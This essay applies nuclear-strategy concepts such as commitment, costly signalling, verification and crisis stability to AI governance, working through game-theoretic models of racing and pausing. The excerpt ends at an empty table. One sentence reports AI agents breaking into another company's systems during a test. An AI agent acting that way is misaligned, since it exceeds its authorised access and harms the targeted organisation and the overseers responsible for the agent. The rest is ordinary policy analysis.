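# Commitment, signalling, verification and escalation control: using nuclear strategy in AI governance

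## The nuclear concepts and the oversight problems they might serve

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states that could destroy one another threaten, reassure and bargain with each other, and how they avoid war. American economists, political scientists and historians developed much of it in the 1950s and 1960s, at universities and research institutes such as the RAND Corporation. AI governance, a much younger field, concerns the rules and institutions by which governments and companies decide who may build powerful artificial intelligence, on what conditions, and who checks that those conditions are met. Its researchers borrow freely from the older field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes; a government effort like the Manhattan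 Project, which built the first atomic bombs; and a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by companies called frontier developers. To train such a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. Compute is the processing power this takes, measured either in operations (FLOP) or in the specialised chips that perform them. Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Several of the scholars whom Hatz reviews treat chips as AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. The weights have no such nuclear equivalent because, unlike a warhead, they can be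 copied and sent electronically to many people.

The practical question is how to bring about restraint, which here means deciding not to build, deploy or use an AI capability despite being able to. Restraint is hard for rivals when each suspects that the other will take advantage of it, a problem that nuclear strategists worked on for years.

### Rivals with a common interest

Much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used a distinction from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a constant-sum game, the players' gains always add up to the same total ($u_A + u_B = k$), so more for one means less for the other. He thought a war of complete extermination might be constant-sum, but that hardly anything else in international affairs is. Most conflicts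 are variable-sum, meaning that some outcomes are worse for both sides than others, so both have reason to avoid them. "Winning" then means doing well by one's own values, whatever the adversary gets. He compared such conflicts to strikes, in which employees who bankrupt the employer have not succeeded and the most successful strike may be one that never takes place.

The idea that adversaries can have common interests seems obvious now. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him he had thought conflict and common interest were separable until he read the book. The idea was also politically awkward in Washington. Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that memories of McCarthyism were still vivid in the late 1950s, and that anyone who claimed to share interests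 with Moscow risked looking soft on Communism.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay that first appeared in 1960, named several interests the superpowers shared. Both would gain if striking first brought less advantage. Both wanted to avoid a war set off by a false alarm, a loss of control or a third party, and both might save money by dropping efforts that cancelled each other out. None of this required trust, and Schelling thought the two sides might understand each other better if they admitted their distrust. He pointed to ancient despots who hated one another but exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

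Arms control, in this school's sense, is military cooperation between potential enemies. Schelling and Morton Halperin gave it three aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961): to avoid a war that neither side wants, to minimise the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to curtail "the scope and violence of war" if it comes (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Heroes of Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Disarmament is only one possible means. Schelling pointed out that arms control might call for more weapons, or different ones, and could cost more than the arms race it replaced. It also did not need a treaty, because each side could take a step, or stop doing something, and keep to it only as long as the other did the same.

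Jervis finds two postulates underlying arms control theory: that hostile states almost always share some interests in military policy, and that good arms control and good military policy do not conflict. He accepts the first even for a highly aggressive adversary, since such an adversary can still stumble into a war it does not want. He doubts that the second holds against such an adversary, because a state facing an aggressor may have good reason to keep the aggressor's forces vulnerable, the opposite of what arms control would call for. He also attributes the great arms-control successes of the Gorbachev years more to change inside the Soviet Union than to intellectual ingenuity. Coming from someone sympathetic to the theory, this judgement is a caution to anyone who hopes that clever design alone will lead rivals to restrain AI.

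### The working vocabulary

Deterrence means keeping another actor from taking a step by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. On 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Such a threat must come with a promise not to retaliate if the adversary holds back, since an adversary who expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act or stop something already under way. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the side making it has to move first, whereas a deterrent threat can stand for as long as nobody takes the forbidden step.

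Kennedy's threat raised doubts about whether a president would really carry it out. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, that the threat contradicted the administration's own policy of keeping its responses in proportion. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe the actor will carry out when the time comes. The obstacle is often a commitment problem, in which the actor is sincere today but will have reason to go back on its word later, and everybody can see this. The remedy is to remove one's own way out. Years later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling expressed the idea with a line from his 1960 book, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

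West Berlin was the standard case. About 7,000 American soldiers were stationed there, deep inside Communist territory, and they were far too few to stop the Soviet army. But Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there, so Washington could not stand by. He also warned against loosely defined commitments. The Western powers had clearly committed themselves to holding their own sectors, but their obligation to the city as a whole was vague. When the Berlin Wall went up, they chose the interpretation that did not require them to knock it down.

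A costly signal is an action that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now Taiwan, alongside a treaty with its government. Schelling interpreted this as a ceremony meant for China and the Soviet Union. The United States publicly staked its prestige on defending the island, which made retreat far more damaging than if it had stayed silent. A government that meant to abandon the island would have been unlikely to do this. Schelling thought such resolutions would have carried less weight if Congress had passed one for every small territory.

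Signals convey what an actor intends to do, while verification is the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. In 1960 both superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement or any right to inspect each other. Schelling judged that the Soviet Union had probably kept to the moratorium, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. He thought the moratorium lasted because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did so itself. The arrangement was fragile, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Between two conferences in the formal test-ban talks, someone had worked out "decoupling", a way to muffle an underground explosion, which suddenly made a ban look harder to police than it had the year before. Schelling expected such surprises in any negotiation over weapons technology.

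Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Jervis reports that this incident convinced Kennedy that he could not let the situation continue. Schelling had already built a theory on such loss of control. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a person may fall despite every effort to stay up. Brinkmanship means stepping onto that slope while roped to an adversary, so that both risk falling.

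Crisis stability, finally, means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Suppose that a side loses $F$ in a war if it strikes first, a larger amount $S$ if it waits and is attacked, and nothing if there is peace. A government that puts the chance of an attack at $p$ expects to lose $pS$ by waiting and $F$ by striking, so it has reason to strike once $p > F/S$. With $F = 50$ and $S = 100$, even a government that would much prefer peace has reason to attack once it thinks an enemy attack more likely than not. The enemy can make the same calculation, which increases the danger. If $F$ is 95 instead, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and a scare alone is no longer reason to attack. Missile submarines interested Schelling because a surprise attack could not easily destroy them, so their owner had no need to fire in a hurry.

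The early theorists considered only the advantage of going first and the perceived likelihood of war. Jervis noticed that a state may also expect to do badly even if peace lasts. If it expects to lose $c$ in peace (where $c$ is less than $F$), the threshold falls to $(F - c)/(S - c)$. With $F = 95$, $S = 100$ and $c = 80$, it falls from 95 to 75 per cent without any change in weapons.

### Three relationships of oversight

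In the tradition that Jervis describes, theorists wrote about relations between states, which have no higher authority to enforce their bargains. AI oversight takes place between governments too, but also between a government and a developer, and between developers.

Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, gives examples of how uneven efforts are across the three levels. Between governments, he found mostly forums for discussion, such as the summits on responsible military AI and a United Nations advisory body. Laws governing developers included the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, and China's algorithm registries. Britain had set up an institute to study what advanced models can do. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each published a voluntary safety framework setting out which model capabilities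 trigger which safeguards. Jones judged that efforts across all three levels were uncoordinated and lacked sufficient verification.

The nuclear concepts apply differently to relationships between states, between a government and a company, and between developers. A government that doubts a company's promise can write it into law, demand documents and go to court, but it can't do this to a rival state. The same government may also want the company to beat foreign competitors, which gives it a conflict of interest as a regulator. Two developers may be subject to the same legal system, yet each may fear that the other will take its customers if it holds back a model, which is similar to the fear that drives an arms race.

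The relationships also depend on one another. Private firms do most AI training, so an agreement between two governments to limit it is worth little until each government binds its own companies. Schelling passed on a relevant idea from the lawyer Roger Fisher, which was to write the international obligation into each country's domestic law so that each government enforces it against itself.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

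Hatz provides the fullest survey of how work on AI risks and governance draws on the nuclear domain, covering 43 works. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain for insight. She excluded those that mentioned the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to cover particular military uses of AI.

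She sorts them by the problem that they address:

- **The early years of a transformative technology.** These authors study the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed attempts at international control. One recurring case is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way to lock in American dominance.
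- **International security and strategy.** Here the authors model technology races, adapt deterrence (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threat of sabotage, belongs here) or study past cooperation on nuclear safety. One race model yields the uncomfortable result that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages faster deployment of immature systems.
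- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA dominates, and verification is the recurring worry.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The model is the nuclear power plant more than the bomb. One proposal would have developers demonstrate in advance that their activities keep certain risks below a set threshold, as nuclear regulators require of operators.

Hatz argues that most of these authors are not trying to transplant a nuclear policy to AI, in reply to the usual objection that the two technologies differ too much for the comparison to help. She finds three other uses for it. First, developed theories of deterrence and stability give people the concepts to state exactly how AI competition differs from nuclear competition. Second, nuclear history offers warnings. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, for instance, and one author concludes that AI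 developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Third, the comparison widens the range of options that people will discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing the most dangerous technology of their day to an international authority.

The reply is a good one, but the evidence for it is skewed, because a scholar who examined the comparison, found nothing useful in it and said so briefly would probably not be among the 43. The review also records how authors use the analogy, not whether a government that followed their advice would be better off. Hatz herself repeats the historians' caution that the nuclear age happened only once, so there is no second case to compare it with. The third use seems to me the weakest of the three as a guide to design. The fact that people once took a radical plan seriously is a reason to discuss its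 successor, but that plan failed.

### Borrowing a concept and copying an institution

The IAEA relies on conditions that it did not create alone. Its inspectors account for physical material, which sits in identifiable facilities, under governments that have agreed to let them in. An AI version would need a counterpart to each of these conditions and may fail if even one is missing. The works in Hatz's review give reasons to doubt that the counterparts exist: software is diffuse and changes quickly, private companies do much of the building, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The IAEA itself has struggled with enforcement.

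Borrowing a concept from nuclear strategy requires less similarity between nuclear weapons and AI than drawing an analogy does. A commitment problem, for example, requires only an actor who will later have reason to break its word and another who can foresee this. Neither has to be a state or have nuclear weapons. Schelling took his ideas from economics and game theory and tried them on strikes, price wars and extortion. They were general ideas about bargaining before anyone applied them to missiles, so applying them to AI companies is a smaller step than the phrase "nuclear analogy" suggests.

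In a middle case between these two, researchers borrow the reasoning behind a nuclear control but not the methods used to enforce it. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly by controlling a scarce input, fissile material, and advocates of compute governance want to do the same with advanced chips. Hatz notes that they concede two limits: chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and once somebody releases a model's weights, controlling the chips that trained it may achieve little.

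AI governance still resembles nuclear strategy in some ways, and each nuclear concept has its own assumptions. Deterrence assumes an adversary who hears the threat, understands it and can control those who act in its name. Schelling remarked that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. He described Western diplomats in the early 1950s warning Iran's prime minister, Mossadegh, of ruin, with no sign that the message was getting through. A government that hopes to deter a foreign AI project similarly faces the question of whether the people who receive the threat could call the project off.

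## Checking whether a concept fits: who decides, what can be seen, who gains

Every other concept in nuclear strategy has conditions of this kind too. It takes something for granted about the people who decide, about what each side can find out, and about what each stands to gain. Someone who wants to use a concept for AI can check it in three steps:

1. List what the concept assumes about decision-makers, information and incentives.
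2. Compare each assumption with the AI case at hand, which may involve two governments, a government and a company, or two companies.
3. Keep the concept if its assumptions hold, adapt it if a change of design can close the gap, and drop it if it depends on something that AI lacks.

People often choose the nuclear comparison for reasons that have little to do with fit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main framework partly because the dangers are of similar scale, and partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Those are good reasons for using the comparison to explain a danger, but they don't show that a method that worked for warheads would work for software.

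The nuclear test moratorium, which lasted for a time without a treaty or inspections, is a useful trial case because a pause in training larger AI models would look much like it. In the nuclear case, two governments could order their own laboratories to stop, and most tests were hard to hide. Neither side expected to gain enough by testing first to accept the other side testing too.

### Who decides

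The Soviet and American governments could stop nuclear tests because they owned the bombs and employed the people who built them. Their control was imperfect, and the officer who shot down the U-2 over Cuba disobeyed his superiors, but those superiors had the authority to give him orders. With frontier AI, a company usually decides whether to train or release a model, and its board, investors and staff may all want different things. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the American military once developed technologies that civilians later adapted, but now depends heavily on civilian innovation. A government in this position hesitates to restrain its companies, because the country might lose its lead under strict rules.

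"The AI race" can therefore mean several different contests. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes games in which participants acted out the development of advanced AI. The games produced races between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies alone appeared especially when governments left companies free to develop AI and ignored the risks. A simulation shows what its players find plausible, which is weaker evidence than a historical case. Still, anyone designing a restraint needs to know which of these races it is meant to stop, because different people could stop each one.

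Formal models tend to leave out divisions within a country. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that countries guide the choices of their firms. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also treat each state as a single actor, though they list this as a limitation and point out that an American governing party is also trying to win the next election. Such a model can show that a joint pause would serve a government's interests, but not whether its companies would comply.

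Much of nuclear strategy consists of inferring an adversary's intentions from its actions. AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on their own, raise a problem with little nuclear precedent, because an attack by an agent may not reflect any person's intention. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anyone who applies nuclear strategy to agents therefore has to add a way of finding out whether somebody ordered an attack.

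### What can be seen

A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which few places produce, and testing one sets off an explosion. Other governments can look for the production sites and the explosions. AI development also leaves physical traces. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) doubt that the United States could hide a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.

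Observers can know that a project exists without knowing what it has achieved. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage discusses this gap in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Companies and countries can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. But even if a government knew exactly where all the world's chips were, it would be unsure what its rivals could do with them, because a data centre in one country may serve another, the same chips can do many different jobs, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

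Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and deeply intertwined, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets, unless there were a way to check with less access. This makes some concepts harder to apply than others. Governments can get some of the information needed to check an agreement on the number or location of large data centres, but they mostly can't get from outside what they would need to check limits on a model's capabilities or uses.

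The danger of AI is also harder to see. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does, and RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that no comparable event has demonstrated the possible existential threats from AI. The essay also rejects as too simple the claim that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. That is a reason not to assume that a comparable AI disaster would be enough to produce governance. Such a disaster might change what governments believe without giving them any way to check on each other.

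Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the riskiest time may be the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. During that period, rivals may misjudge each other's progress. Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack a project that was never going to succeed. Both points count against applying the nuclear test moratorium to AI unchanged, because its members could usually tell when a test had taken place.

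### Who gains

A nuclear weapon earns its owner no money, and using one against another nuclear power risks ruin. AI is a general-purpose technology that makes money and may give its owner a military advantage, but it may also endanger whoever builds it. These facts have opposing implications, and a small calculation helps show how much each one matters.

Suppose two rivals choose, round after round, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each receives $R = 3$. If both race, each receives $P = 1$. If only one races, it receives $T = 5$ and the other gets nothing. *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, uses the same numbers for two firms that bid for contracts and are tempted to undercut each other. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, because each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung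 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a similar table to represent the view of people who think their country must race, and then rejects that view.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose that each side holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Let $\delta$ be the weight a player gives to the next round, which can stand for its patience or for the chance that there will be a next round. Holding back is worth $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. Racing now, and facing a racing rival ever after, is worth $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Restraint lasts if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that

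$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is $2/4$, or 0.5. The threat of losing future cooperation is therefore enough to deter defection even if the chance of another round is only 50%.

If the prize for racing alone rises to 100, as it might if the winner gained a large military lead, the threshold becomes $97/99$, or about 0.98. The players would then need to expect around fifty rounds on average, up from two. The problem is worse if the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets the winner impose its will on everyone else for good. Winning then ends the game, so nobody can punish the winner in a later round, and each player faces a single choice between 100 and 3. The same shift in power also weakens promises made beforehand.

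So far nothing bad has happened to the winner. Add a 10 per cent chance that racing leads to a catastrophe, such as losing control of the system, which costs everyone 1,000. Racing alone is now worth

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = -10.$$

A player still gets 3 when both hold back. If it expects its rival to hold back, it no longer needs the threat of punishment to do the same, because racing would leave it worse off.

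What the player expects its rival to do still matters. The next table gives one player's expected payoff, assuming the danger is 10 per cent whether one side races or both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −100 |
| **Race** | −10 | −99.1 |

If the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and a player that joins in has some chance of a small gain. So there are two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, and each side needs reassurance that the other will choose restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. If each project instead carries an independent 10 per cent risk, two projects together carry 19 per cent, and joining the race is worth about −189, so holding back is better even if the rival races.

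The result depends heavily on the estimate of danger. If $q$ is the chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth $100 - 1{,}100q$, which falls below 3 once $q$ passes about 8.8 per cent. A government that puts the danger at 5 per cent values racing alone at 45, while one that puts it at 10 per cent values it at −10, so the two are playing different games with the same technology. Reassuring the more worried government won't stop the less worried one from racing, because that one would have to change its mind about the danger or face a penalty.

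All these payoffs are invented, but more careful models lead to the same conclusion. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries develop AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives $A$, the other receives $B$, and both lose $c$ if either accelerated. At equal pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival wins with a smaller probability, $x$. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, before subtracting $c$. If $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.25$, this gain is 20. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if $c$ is below 20, while joint restraint is stable if $c$ is above 20. Even when joint restraint is stable, each country accelerates if it expects the other to, because both will lose $c$ anyway.

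Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game that ends when AGI arrives, which happens at random. Joint restraint is easier to sustain if arrival is unlikely in any one round and cautious development is well rewarded in the meantime. The second condition is a problem for commercial AI, because a company that releases a better model sooner can expect more customers long before anyone builds AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a related conclusion using another series of games, in which adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

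Roussel and colleagues model a race to build superintelligence in which one state can be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they rate how bad a catastrophe would be on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that each state prefers a joint pause to racing alone once it thinks a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. That ratio must reach about 8.9 before a state will pause while its rival races. Between those values, a state's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause. A lead can make a joint pause harder to achieve. If one state is ahead by 0.2 on the model's abstract scale of capability and both rate a catastrophe at 2 or 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival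 does, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence for the quantity that matters in their model, because a government can sign a declaration without being willing to give up a lead. The paper is also a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Experts are also divided. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers that the paper cites, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Governments that consult such experts could easily reach different estimates.

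A government's belief in the danger is not enough either. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous. It will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China going ahead were below 10 per cent. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it explains why leaders who say that AI could kill everyone may still want to build it first.

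The size of the prize is as uncertain as the danger. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country without AGI could disperse its weapons, use decoys or deliver a bomb by other means, and nobody could realistically test a disarming strike in advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right, the prize is closer to 5 than to 100 and the loser survives to respond. Ordinary reciprocity might then be enough, even between governments that think catastrophe unlikely.

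### The case against the non-proliferation model

Proposals for AI often copy nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that this is a mistake because AI is more general than nuclear technology, it lacks an input that governments can keep from others, and its strategic value rises by degrees.

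They note that AI is more general than nuclear technology, whose most important geopolitical use is a weapon and which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses throughout the economy, most of them commercial. This generality is a serious objection to an AI version of the IAEA. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the agency's inspectors check that nuclear material in the civil facilities of states without nuclear weapons does not reach military programmes. Chatham House considers them extraordinarily successful at this, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. But they can do it only because civilian and military uses of uranium can be told apart, which is often not possible with AI.

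AI's generality weakens the idea of reciprocal restraint less, but it means that a country that limits AI gives up medical advances and tax revenue as well as weapons. In the repeated game with a prize of 5, lowering the reward for joint restraint from 3 to 2 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. Designers can respond by restricting as little as possible, for example only the largest training runs.

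Horowitz and Kahn argue that the non-proliferation regime works as an export cartel, whose members control materials that others cannot get without them. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and a few firms dominate their production, including TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch machine maker ASML. Yet smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. If freely available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the frontier does little to limit those uses. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay the spread of the technology but cannot prevent it.

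This defeats any plan to keep AI permanently out of certain countries' hands, but it is a weaker objection to limiting frontier AI. Brundage argues that governments can still find the most advanced chips as long as making them takes enormous factories, wherever those are. A pause between the United States and China wouldn't require either to deprive the other of chips, only to know roughly where the chips are and what they are used for. Exclusion was only partial even for nuclear weapons. One reader of the article, who says he helped to establish non-proliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s, replied that nine countries now have the bomb.

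According to Horowitz and Kahn, a state either has nuclear weapons or it does not, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. AI is more like engines or electricity, where performance matters. This makes deterrence harder, because it requires a recognisable step to forbid, and a slightly better model is hard to single out as one. It also makes reciprocity easier to sustain. If no single advance is decisive, neither side is strongly tempted to cheat in any one round, and the other has time to respond. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If it did, the gain from cheating would rise sharply and the repeated game would break down.

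They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for widely used technologies. That seems right for most AI products. But airlines and telephone companies gain from following a common standard, and a standards body can do little when one party expects to gain a great deal by breaking the rule. Nuclear strategy is still more useful for that problem. Horowitz himself co-edited the collection to which Fearon and Mueller contributed. Its introduction, which he co-wrote, reports broad agreement among the contributors that traditional arms control is unsuitable for AGI, but it still uses categories from deterrence theory.

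### The Finnish case for borrowing more

McNamara thinks the debate has been too narrow. He accepts that AI is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon and that private industry has a much larger role in AI, but he sees value in four ideas from arms control: expert communities, taboos, strategic stability and a method for reducing tension step by step. The three-step test produces a different result for each.

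The idea of an expert community is the easiest of these concepts to apply to AI. Scientists who understood nuclear weapons helped to design safeguards and warned the public, and AI researchers have done some of the same. But the concept assumes that experts are independent, and that assumption needs adapting. Nuclear scientists worked mainly on government programmes, while many AI experts have a financial stake in the companies they assess. McNamara himself raises this worry.

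He also hopes that a global treaty could stigmatise dangerous kinds of AI, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) helped to stigmatise the bomb. A taboo requires agreement on what is forbidden, and he concedes that this is harder for a technology with so many uses. The NPT also came into force only about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. One study reviewed by Hatz attributes the treaty to incentives, since the superpowers agreed only once they were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. On that account, a taboo on some forms of AI would probably have to follow a change in what the great powers want, though it could then help to sustain that change.

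Strategic stability fits less well, at least as McNamara uses it. He applies the term to great powers agreeing on AI safety principles. Nuclear strategists use it more exactly, and their meaning includes crisis stability, which requires that neither side have reason to strike first in a crisis. Two states could sign the same safety principles and still each have reason to sabotage the other's data centres in a crisis. Anyone who applies the term to AI should therefore also assess whether either state would gain by striking first.

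The last idea is Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), a Cold War proposal in which one power voluntarily takes the first step and keeps trying to persuade others to respond. It needs no treaty or central authority, so it passes the test on decision-makers more easily than most, and a company could try it as well as a government. McNamara suggests that the European Union might begin, because it puts less emphasis on military advantage and is behind the United States and China. He adds that slowing the race would help the EU keep up. That is a good reason for the EU to make the offer, but it also justifies its rivals in discounting it, since a losing competitor would propose a slowdown whether or not it cared about safety. Rivals could learn much more from the same step if the leading country took it.

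## Sending and reading signals of intent

Rivals learn little from most statements about restraint, or from a losing competitor's proposal to slow down. A government that intends to limit its AI programme will say so, but one that intends to race has good reason to make the same claim, because the claim may persuade a rival to slow down. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it.

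Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how little such talk should count. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival is restrained. A restrained rival would promise a pause with probability 0.95, and an aggressive one with probability 0.9. After hearing the promise, the observer should believe that the rival is restrained with probability

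$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 0.41.$$

The promise moved the estimate by about one percentage point. Suppose the rival then does something that 60 per cent of restrained governments would do but only 10 per cent of aggressive ones. By the same formula, the estimate rises to 80 per cent. If the rival could have done it and didn't, the estimate falls to about 23 per cent.

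Talk is more useful when speaker and listener want nearly the same thing. Two governments that both fear a false alarm have little reason to lie to each other about one, but much more reason to lie about how fast they are building AI.

### How much a signal has to cost

In this example, a sender wants its rival to believe it is restrained. That belief is worth 10 to a sender that is restrained, because the two can then cooperate for a long time. It is worth 6 to an aggressive sender, which gains only a head start until the rival finds out. A sender that stays silent gets nothing. The table shows what each type of sender would gain from a signal that the rival believed.

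| Cost of the signal | Restrained sender | Aggressive sender | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | Both send it |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | Only the restrained sender sends it |
| 12 | −2 | −6 | Neither sends it |

A signal that costs 8 separates the two senders because only the restrained one will send it, so the rival can believe it. If the signal costs 4, the aggressive sender sends it too, and the rival has no reason to change its earlier estimate. If it costs 12, even the restrained sender stays silent, and a rival that takes silence for hostility will misjudge that sender. Any cost between 6 and 10 would work, so a signal that costs 6.5 is as informative as one that costs 8 and wastes less. If a head start could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the aggressive sender might value being believed at 100, and it would then copy any signal the restrained sender was willing to send.

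A signal doesn't have to cost both senders the same amount. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an honest sender may pay nothing at all. For example, suppose a developer gives a regulator a deposit worth 8, which the regulator returns if the developer keeps its promise. A restrained developer ends up with 10, instead of the 2 it would have without the refund, while an aggressive one that breaks its promise still ends up with −2.

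The deposit works only if the regulator detects the breach. If it detects breaches half the time, the aggressive developer expects to lose 4 and gain 6, so it pays the deposit and cheats. If the regulator detects a breach with probability $p$, the deposit must exceed $6/p$, which is 12 here. Somebody must also hold the money and decide when to return it. A regulator and the courts can do that for a company, but two rival governments would first have to find a third party they both accept.

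### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by spending resources now that it won't get back, or it can tie its hands by ensuring that it will be worse off later if it breaks its word. That later harm is often an audience cost, the damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for publicly backing down.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals, sinking costs and tying hands, differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these differences gives four possible signals, and scholars had named only two. Quek called the others installment costs, which the sender will incur in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can offset by doing what it said it would.

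Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used the same four types in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of AI signalling for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The AI examples below come from their study, and the nuclear ones come from Quek, except for the Formosa resolution.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Depends on later conduct? | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
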